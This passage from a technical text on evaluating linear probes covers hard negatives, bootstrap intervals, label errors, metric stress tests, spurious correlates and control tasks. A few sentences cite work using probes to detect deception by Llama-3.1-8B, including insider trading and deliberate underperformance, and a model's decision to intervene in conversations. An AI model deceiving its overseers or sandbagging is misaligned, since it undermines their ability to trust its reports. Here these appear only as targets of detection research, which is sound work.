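A more deliberate approach is to include negatives that resemble the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for methods that detect or control concepts in language models, does this using words with several meanings. For a concept such as river banks, the negatives would include texts about banks that lend money. These hard negatives appear only in the evaluation data, so a probe cannot learn to reject them during training.

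A test set still needs ordinary negatives as well as hard ones. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that separated phrases such as "social security" almost perfectly from near misses, which contained just one of the two words. In a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. The probing set didn't reveal most of these false alarms, even though it contained the most similar negatives.

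Hard negatives also make the false-positive rate unrepresentative. If half the negatives are near misses, a probe may produce far more false positives than it would on ordinary text. Calibrating for prevalence can't correct this, because the formula is valid only when the negatives are typical. The simplest solution is to report separate false-positive rates for ordinary and hard negatives, and to estimate precision in use from the ordinary rate alone.

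Scores can also mislead when positives and negatives come from different sources. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal its decision to intervene in a conversation. The positives came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the negatives came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe could score well by telling the two sources apart. When the researchers repeated the test within single families of scenarios, probes that read activations from before the model's reasoning did little better than a text-only baseline. Probes that read activations from after the reasoning still scored close to the maximum. Switching between accuracy, F1 and kappa could not have revealed the problem in the mixed test set.

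The data also influence which direction a probe learns. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained probes for the same 32 concepts on each of their two image collections. The probes had average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88 on their own collections, but the two directions for a concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. A high score on one test set is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the only direction for its concept, or the best one.

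### How many positives

The number of positives limits how precisely anyone can measure recall. If a test set has n independent positives, the standard error of recall is

√[recall × (1 − recall)/n].

With 20 positives and a recall of 0.80, the standard error of recall is √(0.16/20), or about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, so the probe could be mediocre or excellent. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 400 positives, which means labelling about 40,000 tokens at a prevalence of 1%. Adding only negatives doesn't help, because recall is calculated only from positives.

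The uncertainty in F1 and kappa comes from both hits and false alarms, and their standard errors have no equally simple formula. Researchers often use the bootstrap instead, drawing new test sets from the existing one and measuring how much the score varies. In the stratified version, they resample each class separately. For Probe B, each new test set consists of 100 draws from the 100 positives and 9,900 draws from the 9,900 negatives, with repeats allowed. The researcher calculates F1 for several thousand of these sets and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

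The F1 interval for Probe B is roughly 0.48 to 0.59. The causality probe from *Pride and Prejudice* found six of eight positives and raised six false alarms. Its interval is roughly 0.38 to 0.82, so its F1 of 0.60 shows little more than that the probe is neither useless nor perfect.

Resampling each class separately keeps the prevalence fixed. This is appropriate when the researcher chose the number of positives, as in a balanced test set. If the positives are those that happened to occur in a sample of text, an ordinary bootstrap also captures the uncertainty about prevalence, but some of its resamples may contain no positives.

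In *PRISM*, one model produced only two unsafe responses in the validation set. If both count equally, missing one would lower the probe's balanced accuracy by 25 points. Both responses also came from the same family of scenarios, out of 11 families. If a researcher resampled whole families with replacement, about 35% of the resamples, or (10/11)¹¹, would leave out that family and contain no unsafe responses.

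Stratifying would have prevented the undefined scores, but it couldn't have provided evidence about unsafe responses in other scenarios. Tokens from the same passage can also resemble each other. If several positives come from one document, resampling whole documents is safer, though it usually widens the interval.

The bootstrap also fails when a probe makes no errors on one of the classes. If the probe finds all eight positives in a test set, every stratified resample will have a recall of 1, and the interval for recall will have no width. But a probe with a true recall of 0.69 would find all eight about 5% of the time. An exact binomial interval is a better choice in such cases.

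To compare two probes, the researcher should score both on the same resampled tokens and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. Some tokens are difficult for both probes, and taking the difference removes much of this shared variation. The probes' separate intervals can overlap even when one probe is reliably better.

### When the labels are wrong

A few wrong labels can greatly change the score for a rare concept. Suppose the concept is truly present in 100 of 10,000 tokens, and annotators mistakenly label 0.5% of the negatives "present". That adds about 50 false labels to the 100 correct ones. A perfect detector marks the 100 true instances and appears to miss the other 50. Its accuracy is 99.5%, but its F1 is 200/(200 + 50) = 0.80, and its kappa is also 0.80.

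If e is the share of negatives with a false "present" label, the F1 of a perfect detector is

2π/[2π + (1 − π)e],

where π is the true prevalence. The rarer the concept, the more damage the same error rate does. At a prevalence of 0.1%, with 0.5% of the negatives mislabelled, a perfect detector would score only 0.29.

Labelling errors lower balanced accuracy and AUROC too. About a third of the labelled positives are really negatives, so a perfect detector has an apparent recall of 0.67 and a balanced accuracy of 0.83. Its AUROC is also 0.83 if the mislabelled tokens score like other negatives.

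Labelling errors in the opposite direction affect the metrics differently. If annotators overlook 33 of the 100 true instances and make no other mistakes, a perfect detector appears to raise 33 false alarms. Its F1 is again 0.80, but its balanced accuracy and AUROC are both about 0.998, because 33 false alarms are a tiny share of the negatives. AUROC is therefore a better choice than F1 when the labels are likely to be incomplete.

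The Stack Exchange tags are a realistic case, since Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that users leave out secondary topics more often than they add irrelevant ones. A post that mentions Europe but is tagged only "PhD" and "applications" would count as a false positive for a feature that correctly detects Europe.

Labels from language models can contain either kind of error. Chen and colleagues checked the generated references with a database and a language model with web search, and two experts agreed with 93% of 200 sampled verdicts. That level of agreement may be adequate when both correct and wrong references are common. But if 7% of the negatives for a concept with a prevalence of 1% were wrongly labelled "present", even a perfect detector would have an F1 of only 0.22.

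Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of their training labels at random but left the test labels unchanged, so their scores still measured how well the probes detected the real concept. Systematic errors in both the training and test labels are harder to notice. If annotators always mistake the same kind of token for the concept, a probe can learn that mistake and score higher than a perfect detector.

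Checking the labels of a rare concept takes fairly little work, because a small number of tokens cause most of the distortion in the score. In the first example, someone who reread the 150 tokens labelled "present" could remove every error without looking at the other 9,850. To find overlooked instances, a researcher can read the probe's false alarms, but correcting only those labels favours that probe over any other. It would be fairer to pool the tokens marked by each probe being compared and have someone label them without knowing which probe marked which.

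## What experiments on concept detection show about the metrics

In the examples above, a few wrong labels changed F1 far more than accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues used this effect to test metrics on real networks. They corrupted a concept's labels and counted how often each metric's score fell.

### Removing and adding labels

Their paper is about text descriptions of what a unit of a network responds to. A unit can be a neuron, a feature of a sparse autoencoder or the output of a linear probe. They collected 18 metrics and tested them on eight groups of units. Four groups were neurons in image classifiers. Two groups detected bird attributes such as wing colour, and one of these consisted of 112 linear probes on the image model CLIP. The other two groups were output neurons of a small and a large GPT-2, where each neuron predicts one common token.

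The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with a 50% chance. The remaining labels describe a concept that is too narrow for the unit, as if someone had labelled only some of the cats for a cat detector. The extra-labels test gives positive labels to random negatives until the number of positives doubles, which makes the concept too broad. A good metric should score the damaged labels lower in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a drop if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

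They also simulated ideal units that match their concept perfectly, at five frequencies from about 50% down to 0.01%. A metric passed only if it fell in more than 90% of cases in both tests, for both real and ideal units.

Because the paper treats the concept label as the prediction, its precision is a probe's recall and vice versa. This swap also changes balanced accuracy, AUROC and AUPRC. According to the definitions in the appendix, the versions the paper calls "inverse" are the ordinary ones for a probe. The table uses the ordinary names and gives the share of real units for which each score fell, averaged over the eight groups.

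| Measure for a probe | Name in the paper | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Precision | recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| AUROC | inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| AUPRC | inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% |
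| Correlation of score and label | correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Five metrics passed: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the paper's own version of AUPRC. Accuracy failed, as did balanced accuracy and AUROC, whichever way their roles were assigned. Ordinary AUPRC nearly passed. It does well for rare concepts and fell short only for ideal units active on half of the inputs, where doubling the labels makes every input positive and any ranking perfect.

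Precision can't fall when negative examples gain positive labels, because some false positives become true positives and no true positives are lost. When positive labels disappear at random, recall stays the same on average, so it falls only by chance, about half the time. F1 passes both tests because it is low whenever precision or recall is low. Oikarinen and colleagues tried other harmonic means and found that combining two metrics that each pass a different test usually gives a metric that passes both.

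Accuracy has a different problem. A hit becomes a false alarm when its label is removed, but a miss becomes a correct negative. Accuracy therefore falls only if the unit finds more than half of the positives, and even then the drop is tiny when positives are rare. An ImageNet class covers 0.1% of the images, so deleting half of its labels can lower accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, too little to count. Accuracy did not fall measurably for any unit in either group of ImageNet neurons.

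The bird attributes were much more common, each present in at least 5% of the images. For the linear probes, accuracy fell in 100% of cases when labels disappeared and in 95.3% when they doubled. F1, balanced accuracy and AUROC fell for all or nearly all probes in both tests. The evidence against using accuracy for rare concepts therefore comes from the neurons and simulated units, not the linear probes. But the metrics are calculated the same way for any yes/no answers, so there is little reason to expect probes for rare concepts to behave differently.

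### Kappa under the same tests

Oikarinen and colleagues didn't include kappa, but its value for an ideal unit can be calculated from the formula. Suppose a probe answers "present" on exactly the 1% of tokens that have the concept. If half of the positive labels are removed, π falls to 0.5% while q stays at 1%. If the number of positive labels doubles, π rises to 2%. The table gives the scores against the changed labels. With the original labels, every score was 1.

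| | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.997 | 0.750 |
| Precision | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Recall | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| κ | 0.664 | 0.662 |
| MCC | 0.705 | 0.704 |

If γ is the concept's original prevalence, kappa falls to 2(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ) when half of the labels disappear and to 2(1 − 2γ)/(3 − 4γ) when they double. Both values rise toward two thirds as the concept gets rarer, so kappa loses at least a third of its value at any prevalence up to 50% and would pass both tests for ideal units. F1 always loses exactly a third, so these tests are no reason to prefer either metric for a rare concept.

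### Matching units to known concepts

A metric's score can change when labels are damaged even if the metric is poor at identifying a unit's concept. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well metrics identify concepts by using units whose concept they knew, such as the output neuron for an ImageNet class. They scored every unit-concept pair with each metric and measured how well the metric ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. The result is itself an AUPRC, where 1 is perfect and random scores get about 0.

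The table gives the average over ten sets of units and the results for three of them. "AUPRC, roles swapped" is the version that passed the label tests.

| Metric | Average | Linear probes for bird attributes | ImageNet classes | ImageNet classes and broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| AUPRC, roles swapped | 0.84 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
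| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| AUPRC | 0.69 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Correlation did best on average. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that metrics based on yes/no answers lose information by discarding the size of the activation, and that no single cut-off works for all units. To calculate F1, they marked the same share of inputs as active for every unit in a set. F1 was almost as good as correlation when all the concepts were equally common, as ImageNet classes are, but it fell further behind when they added broader categories, which cover many more images. Much of F1's disadvantage may therefore come from using the same share for every unit, which a researcher can avoid by setting each probe's threshold on validation data.

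Using every score didn't always help either. The ordinary AUPRC dropped from 1.00 to 0.11 when broader categories were included, probably because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a neuron for beagles ranks other dogs just below beagles, its AUPRC for "dog" is about as high as for "beagle". Correlation also reflects how much more active the neuron is for beagles. This matters when searching for the best name for a direction, but less when comparing probes for a fixed concept.

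The swapped AUPRC is closer to F1 than its name suggests. When the labels are yes/no, it has only two thresholds to average over, and it simplifies to

precision × recall + (1 − precision) × q,

in a probe's terms. For a rare concept this is roughly precision times recall, or about 0.33 for Probe B. Its success is therefore no evidence for the usual area under a probe's precision-recall curve.

Correlation also has a weakness, because it changes when the scores are rescaled nonlinearly. Oikarinen and colleagues used activations after a sigmoid or softmax, which push most values towards 0 or 1. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores, with class means three standard deviations apart and a prevalence of 1%, the raw score has a correlation of 0.29 with the labels. The yes/no answers at the best threshold for F1 have a correlation (MCC) of 0.63. When a concept is rare, most of the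 variation in the raw score is among negatives, and a threshold removes it. Thresholding can therefore raise the correlation even though it discards information.

### How much the label tests prove

Random changes to labels are a crude model of real mistakes, which usually involve related concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with real categories, replacing a concept with its largest subcategory or smallest parent category. F1 fell for 91.8% of units with the narrower category and 99.8% with the broader one, while accuracy fell for 31.3% and 71.4%. The same metrics passed and failed as in the random tests, so random changes seem to be an adequate substitute in this case.

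The minimum drop required to pass matters more for borderline metrics. On one set of ImageNet neurons, lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised the share of units whose accuracy fell enough when labels disappeared from none to 66%. When the labels tripled instead of doubling, accuracy fell for nearly all units. A sounder criterion, also proposed in the appendix, is that the drop for an ideal unit must stay above some fixed amount however rare the concept becomes. F1 and kappa meet this criterion, but accuracy doesn't, because its drop shrinks in proportion to the concept's prevalence.

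The average of 93.7% also includes one poor result for F1. For the output neurons of a classifier trained on photographs of places, removing labels lowered F1 for only 56.8% of units, probably because the cut-off was too strict. If a unit marks five inputs, all correctly, and the concept has 100 positives, F1 is 0.095. Removing half of the labels raises F1 to 0.109 if three of the five inputs keep their label and lowers it to 0.073 if two do. Oikarinen and colleagues drew the random labels only once per unit in most tests, so chance would have decided whether F1 rose or fell for many of these units.

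AUROC and ordinary balanced accuracy fail a test because they are insensitive to missing labels, but this can be an advantage when labels are incomplete, as the Stack Exchange tags are. Oikarinen and colleagues make a similar point about studies that generate pictures of a concept and treat all other images as negatives, although some of those images contain the concept. But the same insensitivity means these metrics can't detect when a label is too narrow for the direction.

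Even a good metric can mislead if the test inputs are poorly chosen. Some studies of language models save effort by scoring a unit on a mixture of its most active inputs and random ones. When half of the inputs came from the top 0.2%, doubling the labels lowered correlation in only 60.3% of cases, compared with 99.9% on the full data. A probe evaluated mainly on its highest-scoring tokens would likewise look better than it is, because such a sample contains few of the positives that the probe missed.

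### Accurate probes for the wrong feature

The label tests assume the unit detects the labelled concept, or something narrower or broader. A probe can also detect something that merely tends to occur with the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed how well such a probe can score. They trained linear probes on ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each.

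For "horse", for example, they ran the trained probe on new images without horses until they had 50 false alarms. They then trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from ordinary negatives. The second probe's training images contained no horses, but when tested on the real labels, such probes were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the normal probes. On these balanced test sets, those accuracies correspond to kappas of 0.48 and 0.62. The average cosine similarity between the directions of the false-alarm probes and the normal probes was 0.62, whereas the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which occur in similar scenes, had a similarity of 0.44.

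Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a normal probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlates, such as pasture for horses. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the first probe was trained on horses and then used to select the images for the second. Some of what the first probe learned could have passed to the second through that selection. The false alarms may also include animals that share real features with horses. The experiment does show that a probe can get a respectable score without being trained on the concept itself.

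Their other measures look for misalignment more directly:

- Hard accuracy is accuracy after replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes that don't contain the concept.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the probe's output that comes from inside the object's outline.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little of the change in activations lies along the probe's direction when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or swaps the background.

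The table compares five kinds of probe. "Pooled" probes give a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image. Outline-trained probes learn to match a map of the object's position.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| Outline-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 |
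| Logistic regression, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.19 |
| Outline-trained, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 |

With new backgrounds, logistic regression was barely better than guessing. The outline-trained probes had the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest hard accuracy, so choosing by ordinary accuracy would have selected a probe that relied more on the background. Some of the drop could also come from the composite images looking unnatural, which may shift the scores relative to the threshold. Reporting AUROC on the same images would help separate the two explanations.

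The other two measures need a baseline. A probe that weighted all parts of the image equally would get a segmentation score equal to the object's share of the area, so 0.16 could be good for a cup and poor for a building. Augmentation robustness was above 0.9 for every probe, but a random direction in such a high-dimensional space would also score close to 1, because it is nearly at right angles to any particular change. Hard accuracy seems the most useful of the three, and it can also be applied to text. A researcher can collect positives that lack the usual correlate and negatives that have it, then report recall on those positives and the false-positive rate on those negatives.

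Correlations between concepts can also make language-model probes worse. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how often pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in the training data. The correlation between the probes' outputs and the true labels stayed about the same until the correlation between the two concepts passed 0.5, and then fell. A moderate correlation between concepts may therefore do little harm if the training data contain enough examples of one without the other.

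*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes a harder case. Probes were trained on role-playing scenarios to detect deception by Llama-3.1-8B, then tested on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. A search using labels from the new situations found 8 to 15 dimensions of the activations in which a probe trained only on role-play did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. The role-play data were therefore sufficient to find a direction that transfers, but ordinary training did not find it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening can help. This simple change to the training rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, and it does not require knowing what the spurious feature is.

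Even a probe that passes such checks may not give control over the concept. Mueller and colleagues found that steering a model's output with features that looked specific to one concept often changed several others. No score calculated only from labels and the probe's answers can rule out these side effects.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score highly because it has learned the task itself. Given enough examples, it could memorise which words usually have the label, even if the network doesn't represent the concept. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a baseline to check for this, which researchers still recommend.

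Their real task was to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word was. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech, drawn from the real distribution, and used it for all occurrences of that word. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

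| Probe and layer of ELMo | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a probe with a hidden layer did almost as well on random labels as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes memorised less, but still reached 71.2% on random labels. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because the first layer gives easier access to the identity of each word, rather than because it represents grammar better.

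*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that selectivity penalises memorisation without a good reason, and that a simpler probe may misrepresent what the network has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a network can't encode the answers to a random task. Activations usually contain the identity of the word, so some of the control score is due to the network rather than the probe. In defence of selectivity, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared it with another control-based criterion and found that the two largely agreed about which probes to choose. The control score is probably best read as the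 performance that word identity alone can explain.

Accuracy is a poor basis for selectivity when the concept is rare. Suppose Probe B's control version learns nothing and always predicts "absent", as Probe A does. Probe B's selectivity is then −0.4 percentage points with accuracy, but 0.527 with kappa and 0.533 with F1.

To build a control task for a rare concept, a researcher can choose random words whose occurrences add up to the concept's prevalence and label every occurrence "present". The number of words and their frequencies should match those of the real positives. Otherwise one common word such as "but" might supply all the control positives, and a linear probe could detect it almost perfectly. The control probe needs the same training set, class weights and method of choosing the threshold as the real one. With few positives, the result will depend on which words were chosen, so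 it makes sense to repeat the procedure with perhaps 20 random choices and report the spread.

Reporting both scores is also better than reporting only the difference, because 0.9 against 0.6 and 0.4 against 0.1 come from very different probes. A probe can learn the control task only for words that appear in the training data. If many of the control positives in the test set are new words, the control score will be low whatever the probe's capacity, and a test restricted to words seen in training would be fairer.

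For concepts that belong to whole passages, the method's random labels have to depend on something that recurs, such as a prompt's topic or template. If each passage instead gets its own random label, nothing a probe learns from the training passages applies to new ones, so any probe will have a kappa of about 0 on the test set.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists control-task baselines among its standards for probing research, to distinguish real decodability from the exploitation of spurious features. These baselines reveal memorisation but can miss other spurious features. For example, a horse probe that relies on grass would look highly selective, because grass helps it predict the real labels but not random ones. Correcting for chance doesn't expose this reliance on grass either. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports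 probe accuracy corrected for chance, but uses separate experiments to check that the probes learned the intended concepts rather than dataset statistics, and that their directions affect the model's output.
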